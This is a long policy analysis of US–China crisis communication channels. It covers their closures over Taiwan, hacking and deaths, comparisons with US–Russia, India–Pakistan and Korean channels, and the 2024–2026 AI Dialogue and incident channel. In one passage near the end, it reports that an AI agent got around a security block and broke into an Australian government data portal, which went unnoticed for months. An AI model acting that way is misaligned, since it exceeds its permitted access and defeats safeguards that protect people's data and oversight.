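**Hacking.** Beijing closed a channel over hacking charges in 2014, and has announced no such closure since. The February 2020 charges are the best comparison, because the defendants were again serving army officers. Prosecutors accused them of stealing the data of about 145 million Americans from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. China's Foreign Ministry denied the accusation in much the same terms as in 2014, and accused the United States of hacking others.

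One explanation is that Beijing got used to indictments, or had learned that it gained nothing by leaving the cyber group in 2014. A simpler one is that there was no regular government dialogue on hacking left to suspend. A new dialogue had replaced the ministerial talks agreed in 2015, but it met only once, in October 2017, and then lapsed. So it is risky to infer from the later indictments that a hacking accusation would no longer harm talks on a related subject.

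Cyber intrusions that did not lead to criminal charges have done even less to close channels. The 2015 breach exposed records on about 22 million people, but the US government never formally accused Beijing of it. The telecoms intrusions reached at least nine American companies, and US agencies publicly blamed China. In both cases Washington was the injured side, and it kept talking because it wanted Beijing to change its conduct. Beijing had at most an accusation to answer, which it could simply deny.

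The arms package that the US approved for Taiwan in December 2025 was worth $11.1 billion and included medium-range missiles, howitzers and drones, according to *US approves largest arms sale to Taiwan* (Fatimah, 2025). It was about ten times the size of the approvals that Beijing cited when it suspended arms control talks.

China responded on 26 December, nine days after the announcement, by freezing any assets in China belonging to 20 companies and 10 senior executives, banning Chinese organisations and individuals from dealing with them, and barring the executives from entering the country (Zhou, 2025, *China puts sanctions on US defense firms, execs*). The executives included Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril (Fortune, 2025). China also held large exercises around Taiwan a few days later, but did not announce that it was suspending any talks.

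Bloomberg Government's *China Slaps Symbolic Sanctions on US Firms Over Taiwan Arms Sale* (2025) said the measures stopped short of a broader escalation. The law firm WilmerHale likewise expected little practical effect in *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026).

The restraint had at least two likely causes. The two governments had a trade truce that Beijing wanted to keep, and their presidents were planning to meet in 2026. Beijing also had a better alternative to closing channels than it had in 2010, when it could only make vague threats to punish American firms, and its embassy in Washington telephoned at least one defence executive at the weekend on a personal number. By 2025, a law on countering foreign sanctions let it publish a list of targets within days, so it could protest visibly without interrupting any meetings. Beijing may also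 have hoped to get more from Trump by staying on good terms, and in 2026 Washington did pause a further $14 billion arms package for Taiwan (Wu, 2026, *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled*).

### Counts by trigger and by channel

The thirteen closures with a known end lasted a median of 9 months. The next table groups the closures by trigger and shows the thirteen other incidents alongside them.

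| Type of trigger | Closures | With a known end | Median months | Listed incidents that closed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 8 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Loss of life | 3 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| Indictment or attribution | 1 | 1 | 18 | 6 |
| Sanctions | 1 | 0 | None | 0 |
| Military conduct without deaths | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| All | 16 | 13 | 9 | 13 |

Loss of life is the only trigger that closed a channel every time, but there are only three cases, and they differ greatly. In 1989 the victims were Chinese citizens killed by their own army. Excluding that case leaves two, with closures of 9 and 19 months. Still, a comparison with other military encounters suggests that deaths may matter. The incidents of 2009 and 2014 resembled the 2001 collision in most respects except that nobody died, and neither government closed a channel.

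Half the closures were over Taiwan, but disputes over Taiwan do not reliably lead to closures, and the size of an arms sale is a poor predictor of them. Closures seem to depend more on what Beijing stood to lose at the time. It suspended arms control talks in 2024 when they were making no progress, and left every channel open in 2025 when it had a truce and a summit to protect.

The imbalance is larger when closures are sorted by type of channel. Thirteen of the sixteen closures affected military contacts, and the eleven of those with a known end lasted a median of 9 months. Arms control and nonproliferation talks closed four times, in 1999, 2008, 2010 and 2024, but these closures are too poorly dated to calculate a median. The only economic closure in the record is Washington's 1989 cancellation of a visit by the commerce secretary. China closed no economic channel in any of its twelve responses.

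China's closures have also become longer. All six up to 2011 ended within nine months. Four of the six since 2014 have a known end, and those four lasted 10 to 18 months, using the median length of the 2022 measures. One reason is that the earlier closures were mostly partial. Another may be that Beijing now needs the contacts less. Kan reported in 2014 that some American participants already thought the Chinese military valued the contacts less as its strength grew.

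Summits help explain when closures end. In late 2010, while preparing for President Hu Jintao's state visit to Washington, Beijing invited Gates to come just before it. Kan attributes the invitation partly to a wish to improve the atmosphere. The closures of 2001, 2014 and 2022 also ended shortly after summits. A change of president may also help explain the timing. China resumed defence talks five weeks after Obama took office in 2009, having rejected an American attempt to restart them the previous December.

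### How far the counts can be trusted

The sample is small, and the closures are not independent. When China refused Austin's call in February 2023, most military channels had already been closed for six months, so the two closures overlap. The median length also rises to 10 months without the minor closures of 1995 and 2011, and to 12 if the three closures with no known end turn out to be long.

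The table of incidents that closed no channel is far from complete. Washington has approved dozens of arms sales to Taiwan, and officials don't announce that they have decided to go ahead with a planned meeting. The true share of incidents that close a channel is therefore lower than the roughly even split in the two tables. The tables may also miss some closures, which would raise the share. Kan's diary stops in October 2014, so a quiet refusal after a later indictment or arms sale could easily have gone unnoticed.

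Announcements can also exaggerate what a government has stopped. In 2010, China and the United States had discussed several major military visits but not scheduled them, so Beijing could "postpone" exchanges without cancelling anything on the calendar.

Sometimes the incident only gave a government a reason to end something it no longer wanted. The Chinese military stopped sending officers to a Pentagon-run security course in Hawaii in 2002, after Washington began admitting students from Taiwan. By 2010 the US military had concluded that Taiwan's admission was a convenient excuse. Since 1999 China had been running its own course for foreign officers, where it could control the discussion. If the arms control talks of 2024 are a similar case, we can't fairly say how long the arms sales kept them closed, because the two sides might not have met again anyway.

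## How channels between other rival states fared in crises

All sixteen closures in the US–China record involve the same two governments, so it is hard to tell from them what protects a channel in general. Some other rivals have kept channels open through worse crises. The United States and Russia still warn each other before they launch long-range missiles, more than four years after Russia invaded Ukraine. India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear sites on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after they fought each other. But North Korea has cut its hotlines with South Korea four times since 2016, and they are not in use now.

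### Washington and Moscow

The Washington–Moscow hotline dates from 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders occasionally exchange messages over it, but governments seldom publish them, so it is hard to judge how the hotline has fared in recent crises.

A lower-level link has a much fuller record. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and the line between the centres began working the next year. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), staff in Washington are on duty 24 hours a day, translate each incoming message at once and pass it to the agencies concerned. They test the line with their Russian counterparts every two hours. The two governments agree the format of each notice in advance,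 and treaties prescribe when to send it, so no senior official has to approve it or make a phone call.

In 1983, the working group of American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed centres where the two sides would also discuss nuclear doctrine and stay in contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism. According to CIA reports on the negotiations, the Americans suggested various roles for the centres, but the Soviet delegation insisted on a strictly nuclear one. The resulting link was only for passing notices, not for discussion.

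The link can also carry unscheduled messages. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised the alert level of its forces, and the Pentagon's line to the Russian military was down because hijackers had crashed a plane into the building. The deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". In 1995, Norway had told Russia's foreign ministry that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Russia's early-warning system detected the rocket, and President Yeltsin and his commanders considered for several minutes whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. That is plausible, though nobody knows why Norway's notice didn't reach the defence ministry. Gottemoeller was the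 chief American negotiator of New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, so she is not a neutral judge of the centres. She and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an escalation.

Russia at first kept sending notices under New START after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It sent 677 in 2021 and 891 in 2022, although part of the rise was probably a recovery from the pandemic. On 21 February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. Russia made its return conditional on an end to American support for Ukraine's defence.

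The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists the inspections and exchanges of information that stopped. Russia had refused inspections since August 2022. It stopped sending treaty notices on 28 February 2023, and in March it withheld the twice-yearly data on its forces. Washington withheld its own data in return. It kept sending notices until June, hoping to draw Russia back, then stopped those too, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and declined to share flight data from missile tests.

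Notices of missile launches continued because they rest on a separate 1988 agreement, which requires each side to give the date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead. The United States also kept sending notices of major exercises under a 1989 agreement. In March 2023 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that Moscow had halted all exchanges, including warnings of missile tests, but he reversed himself the next day, according to AP's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* (2023). He would not say whether the 1988 agreement covered every test that New START had covered (Westmeath Examiner's *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal*).

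That December, officials expected Russian notices to total less than a tenth of their 2019 number, according to *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023). The centres' day-to-day communications continued as before, but the channel had lost most of the information it used to carry.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep the treaty's limits for another year, but that Washington wanted a new treaty. Six months later the two sides were still not negotiating, which Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) attributed to an American refusal to talk in the current conditions.

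The United States and Russia kept exchanging launch notices after the treaty ended. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries urged all states to give advance notice of ballistic missile launches (RIA Novosti's *США и еще 40 стран призвали заранее уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026)). Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unsound and said it did not concern Russia, which already exchanged such notices with the United States, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

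The high-level dialogue between the US and Russian militaries stopped in 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine. The two governments agreed to re-establish it only on the day New START expired, after a meeting in Abu Dhabi (AP (2026)). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that nuclear risks needed reducing (Blinova (2026)).

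The centres' record on hacking is less encouraging. In 2013 Washington and Moscow began using the link for notices about cyber incidents, which shows that governments can add a subject to a line they already trust. But from 2017 to 2022 the American centre handled only 26 cyber messages, including those with other members of a European security organisation, compared with more than 2,000 messages under New START in 2022 alone. A missile launch is visible and the duty to report it is clear, whereas a government that has suffered or caused a cyber incident has more room to decide that there is nothing to report.

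### India and Pakistan

On 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. It requires them to exchange lists of the sites it covers on 1 January every year. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) dates the first exchange to 1 January 1992. Diplomats hand over the lists simultaneously in New Delhi and Islamabad, and the 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

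India and Pakistan have had serious crises in that time, including the 1999 Kargil war. After an Indian missile accidentally landed in Pakistan in 2022, their next exchange of nuclear asset lists went ahead on schedule (Aaj English TV). The exchange also went ahead on schedule after the fighting of May 2025 (Husain 2026, *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Nuclear Assets*).

On the same date, India and Pakistan also exchange lists of the prisoners they hold from each other's country, under a 2008 agreement (The Standard). On 1 January 2026, India asked for access to 35 civilian prisoners and fishermen in Pakistani custody, according to Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026).

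This run is impressive, but the fighting in May 2025 was a fairly mild test of it. No list was due that month, so neither government had to decide during the fighting whether to hand one over, and both had months to calm down before January. The exchange is also of little use for managing a crisis, since neither side can use a yearly list to explain a strike or ask about one. It does tell each air force which sites its government has promised not to attack.

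### The two Koreas

North and South Korea have several hotlines, some between liaison offices and some between the armed forces. Officials use them to arrange meetings, discuss border issues and avoid clashes. When the lines are working, the two sides talk at fixed times twice a day.

| Cut by Pyongyang | Reason | Restored | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | South Korea's closure of the Kaesong industrial complex | January 2018 | 23 |
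| June 2020 | Leaflets sent across the border | July 2021 | 13 |
| August 2021 | US–South Korean military exercises | October 2021 | 2 |
| April 2023 | None given | Not restored by November 2026 | 43 |

In 2016, after North Korean nuclear tests and missile launches, South Korea withdrew its companies from Kaesong, a business area the two countries ran together in the North. North Korea responded by cutting the hotlines between them (The Korea Times, 2021). While the hotlines were down, South Korean officials sometimes shouted messages through a bullhorn at Panmunjom, the one place on the border where soldiers from both sides stand face to face (Reuters, *What we know about inter-Korean hotlines, unique symbol for testy ties*).

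In 2020 Pyongyang cut its phone lines with Seoul, complaining that Seoul was letting activists send leaflets critical of Kim Jong-un over the border. Reuters also connects the cut to a failed summit between Kim and Donald Trump in February 2019, which Seoul had offered to mediate, so the leaflets may not have been the main reason. Days after the cut, the North blew up the liaison office in Kaesong. Seoul kept calling every day at the usual times, but the North didn't answer for more than a year.

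Pyongyang restored the lines twice within ten weeks in 2021, first on 27 July, the anniversary of the Korean War armistice. In August it stopped answering again over military exercises that Seoul and Washington were about to hold (Kim (2021), *Inter-Korean Hotlines Go Cold*). The exercises went ahead. At the end of September Kim Jong-un told his parliament that he would restore the lines to improve relations, and on 4 October North Korean officers answered again, according to Axios' *North, South Korea reopen hotlines in attempt to mend relationship* (2021).

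NK News' *A hotline history* argues that North Korea has dictated the pace of events by choosing when to answer. The crisis line gives Pyongyang leverage because Seoul wants it and Pyongyang loses almost nothing by withdrawing and restoring it. It is less clear how much Pyongyang has gained from this, since it got attention and some control over timing but did not stop the exercises.

The current silence on the inter-Korean hotlines began on 7 April 2023. *Inter-Korean military hotlines go unanswered for three days* (Ji, 2023) reported that Pyongyang gave no explanation. The day before, Seoul had warned Pyongyang to stop using South Korean property at Kaesong, including buses (Crossing Borders, *North Korea Is Not Taking South Korea's Daily 'Hotline' Calls*). There is no record of the hotlines being restored, even though South Korea's current president, Lee Jae Myung, favours conciliation.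 Lee said in June 2026 that every channel was cut, including the emergency hotlines (Xinhua, *S. Korea says all communication channels with DPRK cut off*, 2026).

On 21 September 2026 a landmine injured three South Korean soldiers in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. South Korea and the UN Command, the American-led force that helps to supervise the armistice, investigated together and concluded that North Korea had deliberately planted mines there. North Korea called the findings fabricated. South Korea wrote to the UN Security Council, and in November the UN secretary-general urged the two sides to resume communication, including between their militaries, to avoid accidents and miscalculation (The Korea Times' *UN chief calls for restoration of inter-Korean communication channels amid DMZ tensions* (2026)). A South Korean defence ministry spokesperson had said in October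 that the two sides were reduced to public statements (Xinhua's *S. Korea urges DPRK to return to dialogue* (2026)). These are a poor way to send urgent warnings to the other side's border troops, though a hotline would not have settled who laid the mines.

### What separates the survivors

The launch notices and the nuclear lists have much in common, and the Korean hotlines differ from both. The New START notices are worth a separate column because Russia stopped sending them but kept sending launch notices to the same office in Washington.

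| Feature | Launch notices (1988 agreement) | New START notices | India–Pakistan lists | Korean hotlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical subject | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed routine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal duty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Low publicity | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Equal need | Probably | Doubtful | Probably | No |
| Result | Continued | Stopped in 2023 | Continued | Cut four times |

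**Fixed routine.** The Korean calls had the most regular timetable of these channels, but Pyongyang still stopped answering them. The timetable may even have made refusing to answer more useful to Pyongyang, because Seoul notices a missed call the same morning. A routine probably protects a channel better when its messages need no reply. For example, a Russian officer can receive a launch notice without appearing to do the Americans a favour.

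A narrow subject and a legal duty both fit the three pairs as explanations for why a channel survives, but the New START notices count against them. These were dry reports on the status and location of individual missiles and launchers, and a treaty required them. Russia still stopped sending them once it had tied the treaty to the war in Ukraine. Washington called the suspension legally invalid, to no effect. A legal duty may still make a channel easier to defend at home. An Indian diplomat who hands over a list is carrying out an agreement, so critics can't easily call it a concession.

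**Low publicity.** India and Pakistan announce their exchange every year, so a channel can evidently survive some publicity. The best evidence that secrecy helps comes from Korea. *DMZ Hotlines Between North and South Korea Restored*, an article on a website about the border, relays a report that South Korea's intelligence agency had its own line to Pyongyang, which stayed open in 2020 and 2021 while the public lines were out of use. If so, North Korea cut the public lines but kept the secret one. The report is second-hand, however, and is weak support for a general rule.

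The explanation that best fits these cases is that channels survive when both sides need them equally. Both Washington and Moscow have reason to fear that someone will mistake a missile test for an attack. Most New START notices instead helped each side check that the other was obeying the treaty, and Moscow evidently decided it could do without that help. In Korea, the South calls every day and the North decides whether to answer. But outsiders mostly judge how much a government needs a channel by whether it keeps it, so the argument is partly circular.

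In this respect the US–China military lines look more like the Korean ones, since Washington usually asks for the call and Beijing declines, as it did after the balloon was shot down. But Beijing does not object to routine notices in principle. It has a launch notice agreement with Russia, and it exchanges military information with Russia and three Central Asian states under agreements of 1996 and 1997. Beijing is on friendly terms with these governments, so the arrangements have not faced a comparable test. Gottemoeller and Zhukov warn that the Chinese government is not used to routine communication without constant oversight from above.

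Three pairs of states are too few to show which feature matters, because there are more features than pairs and the two channels that survived share most of them. Those two also carry notices, a feature not in the table, while the Korean lines carry conversation, so a channel's form could explain as much as its subject. The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 is for alerts, so its form is closer to that of the surviving channels. The governments differ too, and Pyongyang might cut any channel with Seoul, however technical.

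The choice of cases adds a bias, because people write about channels that last. The American centre's own figures include some that didn't. In 2019 it handled about 1,000 notices under the Open Skies Treaty, which let member countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and the centre handled none after that year, even though the notices had been technical, routine and legally required.

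## The AI channels so far, 2024 to 2026

China and the United States have begun official talks on AI twice. The first attempt produced one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, and lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office. The second began in New York on 20 September 2026, and within a week the two governments had announced a regular AI Dialogue and a separate AI incident channel. Both agreements were still in place in early December, after several disputes over AI and a threat over Taiwan. But there is no public evidence that the Dialogue has met since, or that either government has sent an alert through the incident channel.

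### One meeting in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The delegations were badly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an American team of technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, and a Chinese delegation that included political and foreign policy officials. The Chinese delegation was led by the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

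The two governments also wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing saw it mainly as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, "somewhat similar to past climate dialogues", while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If that is right, the AI dialogue could be suspended as the climate talks were. Beijing suspended those talks in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan, because a channel that symbolises good relations is an obvious target when relations are bad.

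Accounts of the agenda differ. Brookings writes that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster's 央视新闻, lists AI's risks and global governance as the topics. Neither government announced an agreement. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia, a US national laboratory, calls the results "modest".

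The one firm result of the period came in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Asia Society, writing before the autumn of 2026, called the nuclear statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments. The statement does not cover the use of AI in the warning systems and intelligence reports on which a president would base a decision to use nuclear weapons, and it includes no way to check compliance.

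No second round of talks followed the Geneva meeting. Beijing suspended the nuclear arms control talks two months later, but it announced nothing similar about AI, and the Lima statement suggests the subject was still open. The channel ended with the change of American president. Asia Society says neither it nor the State Department's post for emerging technology survived the transition, mainly because of how the channel was staffed. One person who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks found the team "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

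Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva meeting and the next official talks on AI, longer than any of the 2022 closures with a known end. The American side was mainly responsible for the lapse, though no incident caused it and neither government announced it. A channel run by a few political appointees can lapse without anyone deciding to close it.

### How the talks restarted

The Trump administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026. Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed officials in both capitals, who began quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May. During the visit, the two presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI.

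The talks took four months to arrange. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* relayed a Reuters report in July that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected little from a first meeting beyond some basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model". According to ThePrint, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think-tank, said Chinese officials were worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. He thought both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis.

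Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and his trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, in New York on 20 September 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate rather than as anything like a treaty.

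Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and on the equipment for making them. This kept the most bitter dispute over AI out of the safety discussion, and it also left out the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

Bessent called the day "very successful", as CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports, while Li called it "not bad". The Chinese account listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

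So responsibility for the AI talks had moved from diplomats and security officials to trade negotiators. This may protect the talks from suspension, since China did not close an economic channel in any of the twelve responses counted earlier. But it could also make them depend on the trade talks. The AI talks also may not stay with trade officials. The Chinese summit text lists the AI Dialogue separately from the trade mechanisms, and neither government has said which officials will run it.

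### Two texts, one agreement

The White House released its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September, after Xi's state visit. The Chinese text followed on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages on AI together, and they match closely except in three places.

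| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| The Dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and on 29 September he ordered the US government to adopt the term. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). If so, Beijing has not kept to the agreement, because the Chinese text and later official statements all use "AI". The difference is harmless as long as both names refer to the same technology, but it shows that the two governments could publish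 different versions of even a short and friendly agreement.

The difference in dates matters more. The Chinese text commits both sides to meeting in a particular month, whereas the American text sets a deadline and so allows an earlier meeting.

Both texts leave the main practical terms open. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. 央视新闻, reporting on the summit for Chinese viewers, called the channel regular and institutionalised, which goes further than anything in the published texts.

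Both governments were careful about what they had agreed to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. On 28 September, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). He also called dialogue with Washington "integral" to the stable relationship the two presidents wanted to build, which is the view of the talks that Geopolitechs attributed to Beijing in 2024.

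CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### Did the November exchange take place?

The US–China AI Dialogue has probably not met as a separate public meeting. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the Dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026).

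On 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the Dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the talks were still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

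Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's security risks and keep it always under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump named "super intelligence", farm products and energy among the areas for more cooperation. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

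Bessent gave a stronger account the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But Bessent's claim rests on a television interview, and the Chinese account includes Xi's general remark about human control but nothing about military decisions, so it is too early to treat this as an agreed rule.

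Neither account of Shenzhen mentions a session of the Dialogue. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article published in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Abiri (2026) recalled that the next exchange was due that month but did not mention that it had happened. No later announcement of one is known.

Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. But when the Board of Trade first met, by video on 13 November, China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week. Both governments had promised a meeting on AI, and it would have been easy to announce. That meeting was most likely delayed, and nothing suggests that either side refused it.

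### Does the incident channel work?

The best evidence that the channel is operating comes from Kevin Rudd, the global president of the Asia Society. He told Chinese state television, in a programme published on 5 October, that he understood it had begun to operate, but he did not say how he knew. Five weeks later, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public statement about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

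Rudd may have meant only that each side had named a contact. That would help in an emergency, because each side would know whom to call. But it would be much less than the American–Russian link for missile notices, which has a fixed format and staff on duty around the clock.

The rules for what to report also seem unsettled. Bessent's September proposal covered incidents that amount to national security events. By November, he was describing prompt warnings of serious incidents involving a country's own models. Under that version, a government would report its own side's failures, which is useful but embarrassing. It is also unclear whether a government would use the channel to complain about an attack by the other side or only to warn of an accident.

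A case from Australia also suggests that a fast line between governments would save only hours if a company took months to find and report an intrusion. In June 2026 an AI agent from the American company OpenAI got around a security block while collecting health data and broke into a government data portal. 央视新闻 reports that OpenAI noticed only in August, when it reviewed the agent's activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. If an American agent broke into a Chinese ministry in the same way, Washington could not send a warning until the company had found and reported the intrusion.

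Abiri makes the related point that an alert is useful only after something has gone wrong. He wants the Dialogue to move on to what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's interest in testing suggests that Washington is willing to discuss such steps, at least as good practice, but Kratsios's warning suggests it would resist binding rules.

### Disputes over AI that did not stop the talks

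The first strain on the new talks came before they began. On 19 September, a day before the New York meeting, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led American forces to board a merchant ship. An intelligence analyst had used a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear material. According to 央视新闻's account of the CNN story, the military was preparing to intercept the ship when an officer looked at the intelligence report again and discovered that AI had helped to write it.

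The talks went ahead the next day. The Chinese broadcaster did not say whose ship it was. If it was Chinese, Beijing had an obvious grievance that its state television chose not to press. Its report welcomed the new incident channel and used the story as an example of the dangers of military AI. Nobody had boarded the ship, which made restraint easier. A boarding, or a death during one, would have been much closer to the incidents that have closed channels before.

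The AI incident channel probably would not have been the right place to deal with such a mistake, because Treasury officials proposed it and a ship at sea is a matter for military commanders. According to the Chinese summit text, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" (Xinhua). Neither government has explained which channel would carry a warning about a military AI system.

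Accusations of distillation (training one model on the output of another) added to tensions in September, but the two presidents discussed AI again in November.

By then there were several new disputes.

Like the 2014 case, the Nvidia case involved an American suspicion of Chinese spying in the field the talks were about, but the differences are larger. In 2014, American prosecutors charged five serving Chinese officers by name. In the Nvidia case, a newspaper made the suspicion public, and there is no sign that the US government formally accused Beijing. China could therefore deny the story without having to defend its officials in public.

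On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips with a rule that covers overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. A reporter asked Mao Ning that day whether the agreement would affect the coming summit. She objected only mildly, saying that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, and added that the two sides were in contact about the presidents' meeting (China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026)).

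Xi and Trump met three days later, and Xi greeted Trump at the airport. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

The chip rule is the strongest evidence that the talks can withstand a dispute. It was an official American act aimed at China's AI industry, and it came just before a summit at which Beijing could easily have shown its displeasure. But Chinese officials had faced chip controls for years, and Greer had kept them out of the AI talks from the start. Chinese demand for American chips may also have mattered less than it once did. Bessent said that Chinese companies were placing few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, as China tried to build its own supply.

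The disputes continued after Shenzhen. The day after the summit, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks, but he did not accuse the Chinese government of carrying them out. Such an accusation would be a harder test for the dialogue and much more like the 2014 indictment.

### The threat over Taiwan

The most serious threat to the talks came from a dispute over arms sales to Taiwan, not over AI. In September, China told the United States that it would cancel Xi's visit if Washington approved any new sales beforehand, according to several sources cited in The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). Beijing did not publicly confirm the threat. The article, from the Japanese news agency Kyodo, adds that the summit was very important to Trump because he wanted diplomatic achievements to show before the November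 congressional elections.

If the report is right, Beijing seems to have been ready to give up the summit itself in 2026. This was unusual, because in 2022 and 2024 it had turned down lower-level contacts but kept the presidents' meetings. The AI Dialogue and the incident channel both came out of the 2026 summit, so cancelling it would at least have delayed them.

Washington approved no new sale, and the visit went ahead. The threat probably deserves little credit, because the United States had already paused a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan after the May summit in Beijing, four months earlier. Trump said then that arms sales could be "a very good negotiating chip". ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) reported that the package was still on hold on 29 September. Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, said that talks on individual deals continued and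 that nobody had told him of any change in policy.

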